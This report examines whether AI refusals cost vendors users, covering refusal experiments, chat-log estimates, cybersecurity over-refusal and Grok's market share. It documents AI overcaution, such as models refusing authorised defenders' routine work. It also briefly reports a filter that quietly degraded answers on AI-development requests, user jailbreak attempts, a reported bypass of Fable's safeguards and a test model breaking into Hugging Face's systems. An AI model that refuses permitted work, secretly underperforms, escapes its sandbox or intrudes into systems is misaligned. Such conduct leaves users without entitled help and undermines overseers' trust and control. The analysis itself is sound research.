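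How often a product refuses could matter as much as how it refuses. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, varied both in an experiment with 599 people in the United States. Each participant asked a simulated AI system 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and the system refused zero, two or four of them. In some groups it gave a short reason for refusing, such as having found conflicting information. Half of the remaining answers were correct and half were hallucinated, meaning false but plausible. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

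| Refusals in 18 questions | Satisfaction with a refusal, no reason given | The same, with a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped when the system refused twice. With four refusals, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the best of these scores was poor. Participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals, although they rated the hallucinated answers less accurate than correct ones.

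Yet the five groups gave the system as a whole statistically indistinguishable scores, including the groups that had met a refusal on more than a fifth of their questions. After the 18 questions, Nahar and colleagues had asked participants how competent, trustworthy, likable and useful the system was, and whether they intended to use it in future. People with a strong need for cognitive closure (discomfort with unanswered questions) were the exception, and rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale.

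This is the most direct evidence that someone can dislike every refusal and still think no worse of the product, but it is a weak guide to the market for two reasons. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, like the technical refusals that Arena voters punished less, and refusals on moral grounds could damage a product's reputation more. Participants also had no personal need for the answers.

The design also explains why participants gave the refusing systems no credit for caution. The researchers had made half of the definite answers false in every group, so participants were right not to see a refusing system's remaining answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered. If a real product refused only when it was likely to be wrong, users could learn over weeks that its answers were more reliable. A session of about 17 minutes is too short to test that.

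### Whether training follows these preferences

If customers prefer partial compliance to a flat refusal, competition should lead vendors to train their models to comply partially. Zheng and colleagues found little sign of this in 2025. They sent two sets of queries to nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and partial compliance was less common than the other kinds of refusal.

They think the cause lies partly in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. They tested five public reward models and also used GPT-4o as a judge. These scorers often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal styles. When the user's motive was malicious, several ranked the flat refusal first. Two instead preferred a full answer to openly harmful queries, whatever the motive. A vendor that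 relied on scorers like these would move away from what users like without intending to. But the largest vendors use private reward models that outsiders can't test, so this explanation may fit smaller developers better than OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI has moved in the direction users prefer with safe-completion, a training method that favours partial compliance. In August 2025 it compared GPT-5, which had this training, with the older o3, which had the earlier kind, and also compared two experimental models, one trained each way. OpenAI reports that safe-completion made models safer, especially on dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, as in much of biology and computer security. It also reports that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe and that the models were substantially more helpful.

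These results suggest that a vendor can refuse less without permitting more harm, at least on dual-use questions. But they come from OpenAI's own tests, which measure the quality of the answers and don't show whether customers stayed longer or paid more.

By 2026, models still often refused requests without giving partial help. In the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested, 39% of refusals included some substantive safer help, and 55% offered help with something else. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across all the models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 6% referred to the vendor's rules. The older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%.

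Li and colleagues didn't ask users what they thought of this, and their prompts were harmful, unlike most of those refused in the Arena. Still, vendors have moved towards telling users that a request is wrong, the kind of refusal that lost most heavily in the Arena. Either the added help makes up for the lecture, or vendors aren't wording their refusals to win votes.

### A natural experiment in chat logs

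Votes and ratings come from people asked to judge an answer. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) instead measured whether people sent another message in conversations they had started themselves.

People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever response they get, so simply comparing refused and answered users is misleading. Users of Koala-13b, a small open-weight chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue if they were refused than if they got an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for differences in the prompts, the gap was about 3 points.

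The method relies on language models picking their words partly at random, which means the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one set of logs, ten conversations open with an identical request for a synopsis of an invented episode of a series based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once. Nothing about the request explains which conversation got the answer, so the split is close to random assignment in an experiment.

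Kireyev started with 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models, drawn from two public collections. One came from a 2023 demonstration site where visitors chose among models, and the other from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models between April 2023 and July 2025. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled whether the first response in each conversation was a refusal. Kireyev then kept the conversations whose first prompt OpenAI's moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, because refusals happen there.

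Next, a program turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. From the embedding and the risk score, Kireyev trained models to predict *e*, the chance that the prompt would meet a refusal, and *m*, the chance that the user would send another message if the model answered. Let *Y* be 1 if the user did send one and 0 if not, and let *N* be the number of refused conversations. The estimated effect of a refusal is

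(1/*N*) × [ sum over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered conversations of (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (*Y* − *m*) ].

The first sum measures how far refused users fell short of the prediction. The second uses answered conversations to correct the prediction, giving the most weight to prompts that looked likely to be refused.

In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, *m* was 0.293 and the user left, so it contributes −0.293. In the answered one, *m* was 0.371 and the user also left. Its weight is 0.497 / 0.503, or about 0.99, so it contributes +0.37. This moves the estimate towards zero, because the prediction was too high for prompts of this kind. Over all 36,410 conversations in those logs, 5,943 of them refused, the estimated loss is 13.4 percentage points.

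Kireyev produced 19 such estimates, one for each combination of model and log, and set aside six as too imprecise. The table gives the other 13. "General" means ordinary traffic on the free chatbot, "risky" means a sample of its conversations chosen for risky prompts, and "demo" means the demonstration site. The last column gives the loss as a share of the users who would otherwise have continued, calculated from figures that Kireyev reports in a check for labelling errors.

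| Model and log | Change in the chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% interval | Share of continuing users lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b, demo | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 42% |
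| Vicuna-13b, demo | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | not significant |
| Koala-13b, demo | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | not significant |
| GPT-4o, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | not significant |
| Llama-13b, demo | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | not significant |
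| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | not significant |

In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal significantly reduced the chance of another message, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. These drops are large relative to the baseline, because most people stop after one exchange anyway. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, 14% of refused users continued, whereas about 27% would have continued after an answer.

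Three of the six other results are close to zero with narrow intervals. One of these is for Llama-13b, a model without chat or safety training, whose ordinary answers were probably so poor that a refusal made little difference. The intervals for GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts and for Koala-13b include a substantial loss, so those two results don't show that refusals were harmless.

### Why GPT-3.5 Turbo came out positive

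For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate suggests that refusals made people more likely to continue. But the interval is wide, because many conversations came from the same users, and it easily includes zero. Kireyev had a model read the messages people sent after a refusal, and these explained most of this odd result. Of the messages with any text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. The share that attempted a jailbreak, a trick to make a model ignore its restrictions, was 17.3%, compared with 4.6% after an answer.

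Another 41% of all follow-up messages were empty. Sending an empty message took one click and made the model try again, and in a spot check it often then produced what it had refused. The model's refusals were short and formulaic, with a median length of 62 characters. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate shrank to +1.9 points, with an interval that still included zero. The extra messages came from people who kept sending the same prompts.

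The same behaviour affects the rest of the table. Across all 13 cases, users retried the request in 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal and attempted a jailbreak or other escalation in about 20%. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer. This measure counts someone arguing with a chatbot as engaged, so the table probably understates the loss of contented users.

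Users can bias the measure in the other direction too. Someone who is refused and pastes the same prompt into a new conversation counts as lost in the first one, even though they haven't left the website. This seems to have been common. In the three largest logs of risky prompts, the same user wrote both conversations in 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs. One user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question twice within a month, dropped the conversation in which it refused, and continued the one in which it answered.

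### How far to trust the estimates

The comparison would be misleading if users differed in some way, beyond their prompt's content and risk score, that made them both more likely to be refused and more likely to leave. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 cases, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched conversations to overturn the result. In the other seven a weaker factor could do it, sometimes because there were few matched pairs. Two of the three alternative methods Kireyev tried gave similar results to the main estimates. The third tended to show larger losses because it matched conversations only by risk score, so it compared prompts that were otherwise unrelated.

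Labelling is another source of error, since a response that declines and then helps a little is hard to classify. GPT-5.4-mini and a second classifier, WildGuard, disagreed on 11% of first responses. With WildGuard's labels alone, all seven losses except Vicuna-13b's remained significant.

The models that refuse most are missing from the table. Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts on the demonstration site, and its refusals were so predictable that there were few comparable conversations in which it answered. Its estimated loss was 24.5 points, but the interval, 13 to 36, was too wide to meet Kireyev's standard. The method works best on products that refuse inconsistently, so it may leave out the ones whose customers are most frustrated.

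Users of the same model can also react differently to refusals. On the same website at about the same time, a refusal from GPT-4o reduced the share of users who continued by 7.6 points on general traffic and 2.9 points in the risky sample. Kireyev takes this as evidence that the effect depends on who is asking. People testing the limits may expect a refusal, unlike those who run into one by accident. However, the two intervals overlap, and the difference is smaller in relative terms (42% against 29%) because fewer users in the risky sample would have continued anyway.

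The losses for the three versions of GPT-4 fall from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points between March 2023 and January 2024, but this doesn't establish that refusals were becoming less annoying. The intervals overlap here too, and different people used the versions at different times.

### From the next message to the subscription

The newest model in these logs is GPT-4.1-mini, and the logs end in July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5 with safe-completion training. They therefore can't show whether partial compliance keeps people in a conversation, which is the result that would matter most to a vendor choosing between refusal and partial compliance. The estimated effect for GPT-4.1-mini is a precise zero, which might be a sign that users mind newer refusals less. But that estimate comes from about 1,000 users, and 96% of the conversations were from people who appear in the log more than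 once.

Few users would notice the total effect. In GPT-4o's general traffic, 540 of 14,848 conversations began with a risky prompt that the model refused. A loss of 7.6 points on those comes to about 41 conversations, or roughly three per thousand overall. As with the Arena votes, each refusal has a large effect, but the effect per user is small except for people whose work or hobbies lead to refusals every day.

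The users in these logs weren't paying customers of the site, so they had no subscription to cancel. Kireyev says the method measures a loss within one conversation, and cites research on a bank's chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and others (2020) as a reason to think that small failures add up. In that research, about 45% of the users who eventually gave up on the chatbot did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. Those percentages leave out customers who met the same failures and stayed, so a vendor can't use them alone to work out how one refusal affects its revenue.

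Vendors could find out whether refusals affect renewals, because they know which customers got refusals and which ones renewed. Businesses that build on a vendor's model could use the same method on their own logs, where labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. Kireyev warns that measuring effects beyond the next message needs a more complicated analysis, since a refusal changes the rest of the conversation and a renewal depends on months of conversations.

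## Complaints about refusals and whether they move customers

Without renewal figures from vendors, outsiders have to rely on complaints. A complaint shows that someone is annoyed, but not how many others are or whether any of them will stop paying. The most useful complaints come from cybersecurity staff, because researchers have measured the refusals that prompted them.

### Defenders whose work looks like an attack

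In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional hackers. They count every refusal as a mistake because everyone asking was an authorised defender. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, though the rate varied a lot by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight model, 6.6%.

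| Task | Share of requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| System hardening (closing weak points in a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The tasks at the top of the table look like misuse because defenders and attackers study the same things. A student who wants to remove a malicious program from a server might ask how its persistence mechanism lets it survive a restart. Someone writing such a program could ask the same question in the same words, and a filter that has only the text can't determine who owns the server.

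Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Attackers often falsely claim to be authorised or to be defenders, and Campbell and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat such claims as a warning sign.

Requests containing any of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 2.72 times as often as the others (30.5% against 11.2%). But the models weren't simply matching words. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of requests contained one of the words, and that almost nine in ten refusals were of requests without any. The words and the claims of authorisation together predicted refusals little better than chance, while embeddings of the whole request did much better. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on Scale's website,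 still calls vocabulary the strongest signal. Campbell also describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, although the paper's count includes deflections and answers too vague to act on.

A program made that count by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help". Three of the authors then checked 200 responses by hand and found refusals in 35% of them, where the program had found 50%. They conclude that their published rates are upper limits. But the 200 responses must have had a much higher share of refusals than the full set for the program to find 50%. The agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 responses it called refusals were really answers, and about 5 of the 100 it called answers were refusals. If those error rates hold for the full set, the mistakes nearly cancel and the overall rate stays at about 12%, but the 43.8% for system hardening would drop to about 31%.

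The study can't show commercial damage. Its models date from 2024, and students in a contest weren't choosing a supplier. The researchers say they correlated each team's refusal rate with its score, but they don't report the result, which would have been the closest measure of the harm the refusals did.

### The dispute over Fable 5

By 2026 the complaints were mostly about filters separate from the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it set filters to send requests on several subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, to the older Opus 4.8. It gave a small group of trusted organisations the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users.

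Users complained within a day. Protos' *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that people who asked Fable to audit smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, got Opus, a weaker model, instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described asking "What is protein?" and also getting Opus, though the same question worked normally by the time the article came out.

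Anthropic's early data suggests these experiences weren't typical. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable. Security auditors and biologists probably accounted for most of the rest. Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so an auditor whose requests kept going to Opus had little reason to choose Fable.

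After the launch, Anthropic published a list of the security work that Fable's filter should stop. It covers work that mostly benefits criminals, such as writing ransomware, but also penetration testing (an authorised attack on a system to find its weak points) and writing exploits, which are part of security professionals' daily work. As a safety margin, the filter also blocks a large fraction of milder tasks, including searches for flaws that other tools can already find. Debugging, patching and taking malware apart should get through, and Anthropic counts blocks on those as probable false alarms. So some of the auditors who complained that Fable wouldn't look for flaws were blocked by a deliberate policy, which a more accurate filter alone wouldn't change.

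The complaint that got the quickest response was about a restriction customers couldn't see. Anthropic had disclosed, on page 13 of the technical document that came with the model, that Fable would quietly give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI describes an immediate outcry from AI researchers. Late the next day, Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to tell users when it applied and to send those requests to Opus 4.8. In comments to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the filter.

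Two days later, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if US researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic defended itself in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* by noting that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The order nonetheless made the product stricter. Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter that raised more false alarms in routine coding.

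Anthropic later made its models less restrictive. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 hands security requests to an older model less often than Fable 5 did. In August, Anthropic also relaxed Fable's biology filter. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, released that November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

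Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If that's right, it answered the complaints with a better filter rather than the kind of loosening Hendrycks predicts. The complaints probably don't explain all of the improvement, since Anthropic had said at launch that it expected false alarms to decline.

### Verified access

A more accurate filter doesn't help a penetration tester, because the filter is designed to block the work they ordinarily do. Vendors have turned to verified access for these customers. They check who the customer is before the work starts, so the model no longer has to evaluate a claim of authorisation typed into a chat.

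OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026, describing it as a way to reduce friction for defenders, and committed $10 million in credits to security teams. By April, OpenAI was promising in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was then giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

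OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a request to demonstrate a software flaw that is already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocks the request or offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for the vulnerable version. With trusted access, the same model writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, will also run it against a live system. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and isn't meant to be much more capable.

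This is close to a side-by-side test, which would be the cleanest way to measure demand. But the vendor decides who may use the looser version, so the number of users depends on its vetting as well as on demand.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", and the company divided the programme into three tiers. Defense Access is for people protecting their own systems, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, and Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's own test of the first two tiers, in which Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges that involved planning and carrying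 out a multi-stage cyber operation.

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not in the programme | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The challenges are closer to attacks than to malware analysis or incident investigation, so many of the 46 blocks may be what Anthropic intends, and approved defenders won't necessarily see 92% of their work refused. The table does show that the product's value for this work depends heavily on the tier, because the same model completed about two-thirds of the attempts when none were blocked.

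Approved customers can still run into refusals. Anthropic's help page for the scheme, *Cyber Verification Program*, advises organisations that are approved but "still blocked" to check that an administrator has switched on their access and that the work falls within their tier. This suggests that the problem comes up, but doesn't show how often.

Approval also has drawbacks. Applicants have to prove their identity and describe their work, and most have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, and a review for Red Team Access may take a few weeks, which is too slow for someone who applies during a break-in. Individuals can get only Defense Access. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user who wanted verified access through Cursor learned that it was available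 to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

Approval covers a customer's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the looser model on its clients' systems needs separate approval, and Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications for products that clients would operate themselves, such as a scanner. But Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security, and Pogorelec reports that Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it even if they are outside the programme. Whatever the safety reasons, this gives Anthropic's product an advantage over any that a new applicant might want to build.

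Companies that already had access have used it in their marketing. NopSec, which sells security software, promised customers "uninterrupted workflows" after joining an earlier version of the programme, and Cycode announced its membership as access to Claude's full dual-use capabilities. Marketing claims are weak evidence of demand, and neither company says it won a customer this way, but the claims do show what the companies think their buyers care about.

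### Whether customers leave

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group, Talos, gives the clearest report of a customer switching models after a refusal. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Bianco, Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco calls this drawback of refusals the safety penalty, and advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready.

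The story is second-hand, and Bianco doesn't name the model that refused. The company it describes changed models for one job, and Bianco doesn't suggest that it cancelled anything. He says most organisations couldn't have done the same, because running open-weight models isn't their business. His employer, Cisco, doesn't seem to have abandoned restricted models either. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber three months earlier, Cisco's chief security and trust officer said that models like GPT-5.5 were making the company's operations much faster.

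An invented example suggests why a frustrated customer might add a second model before dropping the first. Suppose a vendor's model completes 80% of the tasks it accepts, and an open-weight model never refuses but completes only 70%. If the vendor's model refuses a share *r* of tasks, it completes 0.8 × (1 − *r*) of the total. A team that sends only the refused tasks to the open-weight model completes another 0.7 × *r*. The table uses one low refusal rate and three from the Scale study.

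| Refusal rate | Vendor's model only | Open-weight model only | Vendor's model first, open-weight model after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 76.0% | 70% | 79.5% |
| 12.2% (all requests) | 70.2% | 70% | 78.8% |
| 19.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 64.4% | 70% | 78.1% |
| 43.8% (system hardening) | 45.0% | 70% | 75.6% |

A team that can have only one model should leave the vendor once refusals pass 12.5%, but a team that can have both should keep both at every refusal rate in the table. The example leaves out the cost of running a second model, which would be a reason to stay with the vendor, and the time lost to each refusal, which would be a reason to leave.

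A vendor that charges by use would lose roughly the refused share of the team's spending, while one that charges a flat subscription might lose nothing at first. Cancellations would therefore understate the effect of refusals, as would the estimates in Kireyev's *RAW*, which stop at the next message. Total revenue is no better a guide because it reflects the whole product. Anthropic keeps some of this work by sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which gives the customer a second model without the need to look for a second supplier.

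Anthropic has come closer than any other vendor to admitting that a restriction loses it business. In its June statement, it said that its requirement to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". It gave no figure, and it had a reason to stress the sacrifice because it was trying to convince the government that it took misuse seriously.

Bianco argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap that used to make refusals worth tolerating. In the example, narrowing that gap matters more than any change in the refusal rate. If the open-weight model completed 78% of tasks instead of 70%, a team limited to one model would do better to switch to it once the vendor refused more than 2.5% of the team's requests. Every model in the Scale study had a higher refusal rate than that.

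## Sales of products marketed as less restricted

Security teams want fewer refusals because refusals interrupt their work. Elon Musk's company xAI bet that ordinary consumers also want fewer refusals, and marketed its chatbot Grok partly on that basis. Grok's market share is therefore the closest thing to a public test of how much consumers reward a less restricted chatbot. Its share rose quickly through 2025, kept rising during a scandal over sexualised images of real people, and then fell for months.

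### How xAI sold Grok

According to AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode’ lawsuit against Elon Musk’s businesses*, xAI's marketing promised from the start that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most rival products refused. Over time, the "spicy" answers came to include sexual content. In July 2025, xAI added companion avatars, which are animated characters that chat with the user. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore and Zhao, 2025), published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Ani, an anime character with sexual options, was particularly popular at launch.

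Grok's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, also had a "spicy" feature that could make nude videos from AI-generated images. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform* reports that in August 2025, 16 advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and every state attorney general to investigate Grok Imagine. The groups objected that people were using it to make fake nudes of celebrities and private citizens.

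xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users that December. Grok also works inside X, Musk's social network, where it replies to people who tag it in a post. Late in the month, X users started tagging it to digitally undress other people. A deepfake researcher, Genevieve Oh, found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, as Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*.

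### Two market shares from one set of data

Reuters, citing the app-analytics company Apptopia, put Grok's US market share at 1.9% in January 2025, 14% in December 2025 and 17.8% in January 2026, at the height of the scandal. But *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), one of Apptopia's monthly briefs, gives 15.2% for that January, measured as Grok's share of the people who open a chatbot app on a given day.

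Both figures probably come from the same data. In Blacker's brief, ChatGPT had 45.3% of daily users, Google's Gemini 25.2% and Grok 15.2%, a total of 85.7%. Grok's share of that total is 17.7%, which matches the Reuters figure within rounding. The same calculation works for a year earlier, for which Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reports 69.1% for ChatGPT, 14.7% for Gemini and 1.6% for Grok, giving Grok 1.9% of the three-app total. The Reuters figures therefore almost certainly count only these three apps, and the lower series, which covers more apps, is the better guide.

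| Month | Grok's share of US daily chatbot-app users |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 1.6% |
| September 2025 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12% |
| January 2026 | 15.2% |
| February 2026 | 15.3% |
| March 2026 | 13.5% |
| May 2026 | 10.6% (Meta AI now counted) |
| June 2026 | 8.7% (Meta AI now counted) |

The May and June figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because Apptopia's July brief added Meta AI to the apps it counts. Meta AI had 15% of daily users in June, according to Blacker's August brief. Without Meta AI, Grok's June share would have been about 10.2%. On that basis, Grok lost about a third of its peak share in four months but still had more than in September 2025.

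These shares cover phone apps only. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that combines app sessions with website visits. By that estimate, ChatGPT had over 81% of the activity across six chatbots in September 2026, and no rival, including Grok, reached 10%. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 8% of US adults said in February that they ever used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. That is less than a fifth as many people, although Grok's app had more than a third as many daily users as ChatGPT's.

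### Why the share rose

Most of Grok's rise came before the scandal. It gained 13.6 points between January 2025 and January 2026, 10.4 of them by December. Even if all of January's gain came from people who wanted to undress strangers in photos, they would account for less than a quarter of the total.

Grok also started from a very low base. It had no mobile app at the end of 2024, so in January 2025 it had barely begun to use Musk's existing audience. Moore and Zhao counted more than 20 million monthly users by August. X could show Grok to its users every day at almost no cost, which a start-up selling a similarly permissive chatbot couldn't do. Grok's share in the United States was more than double its 6% share worldwide, and Apptopia's March brief links that strength to X's user base.

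Mobile use of Grok rose by nearly 40% in July 2025, but xAI released a much stronger model, Grok 4, on July 9 and companion avatars, including Ani, on July 14. Monthly totals can't show how much each contributed to the increase. Apptopia's March brief reports that over the following months, average time in the app rose from under 14 minutes a day to nearly 22 by February, while churn, the share of users who stop using an app, fell seven percentage points to about 36%.

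The whole market grew too, by 152% over the year in Apptopia's figures. If that figure refers to daily users, Grok's daily users grew about 24-fold and ChatGPT's by about 65%, so most of Grok's gain needn't have come from people who left ChatGPT.

Still, Grok rose from 44th place in Apple's app store on the day after Christmas to fourth in early January, Molla reports. Social Media Today puts January's downloads at more than 20 million, citing figures from the analytics company AppMagic in the Wall Street Journal. Philenews' *Το Grok του Μασκ*, which uses Similarweb data, gives 314 million visits to Grok's website in January, up 16% from December. More than half of the visitors were new, the highest proportion of any major chatbot. But January was also the fourth month of growth in a row, so the scandal added to an existing trend.

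xAI's response to the scandal may have inflated the January figures. It limited Grok's image tool on X to paying users, and at first left the separate app and website largely untouched. A free user who had lost the tool on X could get it back by downloading the app. Apptopia and Similarweb don't count people who use Grok inside X, so someone who made that switch would look like a new customer.

xAI tightened the restrictions on one version of Grok but not the other, which nearly created a natural experiment. Comparing use of Grok on X with use of the app in the following weeks would have been the best available measure of how much the change reduced use, but that would have required xAI's own figures for X.

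### Why it fell

The first decline came in March, two months after xAI limited the image tool. Apptopia's April brief reports that Grok's share fell from 15.3% to 13.5% while the market grew by 5%, so Grok lost about 7% of its daily users. Its US daily users then fell 28.2% between April and June. AppMagic put monthly downloads at 8.3 million in April, nearly 60% below their January peak.

Social Media Today suggests that limiting features to paying users shrank Grok's audience. If so, this is good evidence that consumers reward fewer restrictions, since Grok lost customers when it became stricter. The drop in downloads fits this explanation, but the number of daily users doesn't fit as well, because Grok's share held steady in February, when people who had come only for the images should already have been leaving. People often download an app out of curiosity, and curiosity about Grok was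 greatest while the scandal was in the news.

Competition is at least as likely an explanation. Claude had 1.5% of daily users in January and 13.1% in April, according to Apptopia's May brief. Anthropic has restricted its models more conspicuously than xAI has, especially on security and biology, but Claude overtook Grok within months. The restrictions annoyed security auditors, but they evidently didn't stop Claude from becoming popular with the public, most of whom don't use it to write exploits.

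Apptopia's data don't show that Grok's users were leaving it for a stricter product. According to its June brief, the share of Grok users who also use Claude rose 171% between January and May, to 11.1%, but the share of ChatGPT users who also use Claude rose almost as fast, by 164%, from 1.4% to 3.7%. Apptopia's July brief reports that Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT or Claude then spent more time in Grok than before.

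Apptopia concludes that casual users were the ones leaving Grok. In June, 57% of Grok's users counted as high-frequency, the second-highest proportion among the major chatbots. That would fit a product with a loyal niche, though Apptopia can't tell whether the loyalty comes from looser restrictions, Musk's following or habit.

Grok recovered a little in August after xAI released a better model, Grok 4.6. Apptopia's September brief reports that Grok's US downloads rose 16.6% to 1.9 million, the first increase since January, and that its daily users rose 1.9%, the first increase since February. But average time spent per user fell 13.5% that month, while it grew in the other apps. Claude, the stricter product, also lost users as the market shrank. Its daily users fell 12.4% between June and August.

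Few people pay for Grok. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* cites a Recon Analytics survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174%, or about 450 people, paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026. Compared with Pew's 8%, that share suggests that roughly one Grok user in 46 pays. However, the surveys asked different people at different times, and someone who gets Grok's paid features through an X subscription may not think of it as paying for Grok.

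### What a market share can show

The logit formula from the two-vendor example can turn these changes in share into changes in appeal. If all the other apps count as a single rival, Grok's move from 12% to 15.2% in January means that its appeal rose by

ln(0.152 / 0.848) − ln(0.12 / 0.88) = 0.27,

where ln is the natural logarithm, the reverse of exp. The fall from 15.3% in February to 10.2% in June, with Meta AI left out, is a drop of 0.46.

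The data don't separate those totals by cause. The 0.27 might combine a gain of 0.4 from looser image tools with a loss of 0.13 from bad publicity. It might equally have come from free publicity and an improved app, with no gain from the image tools.

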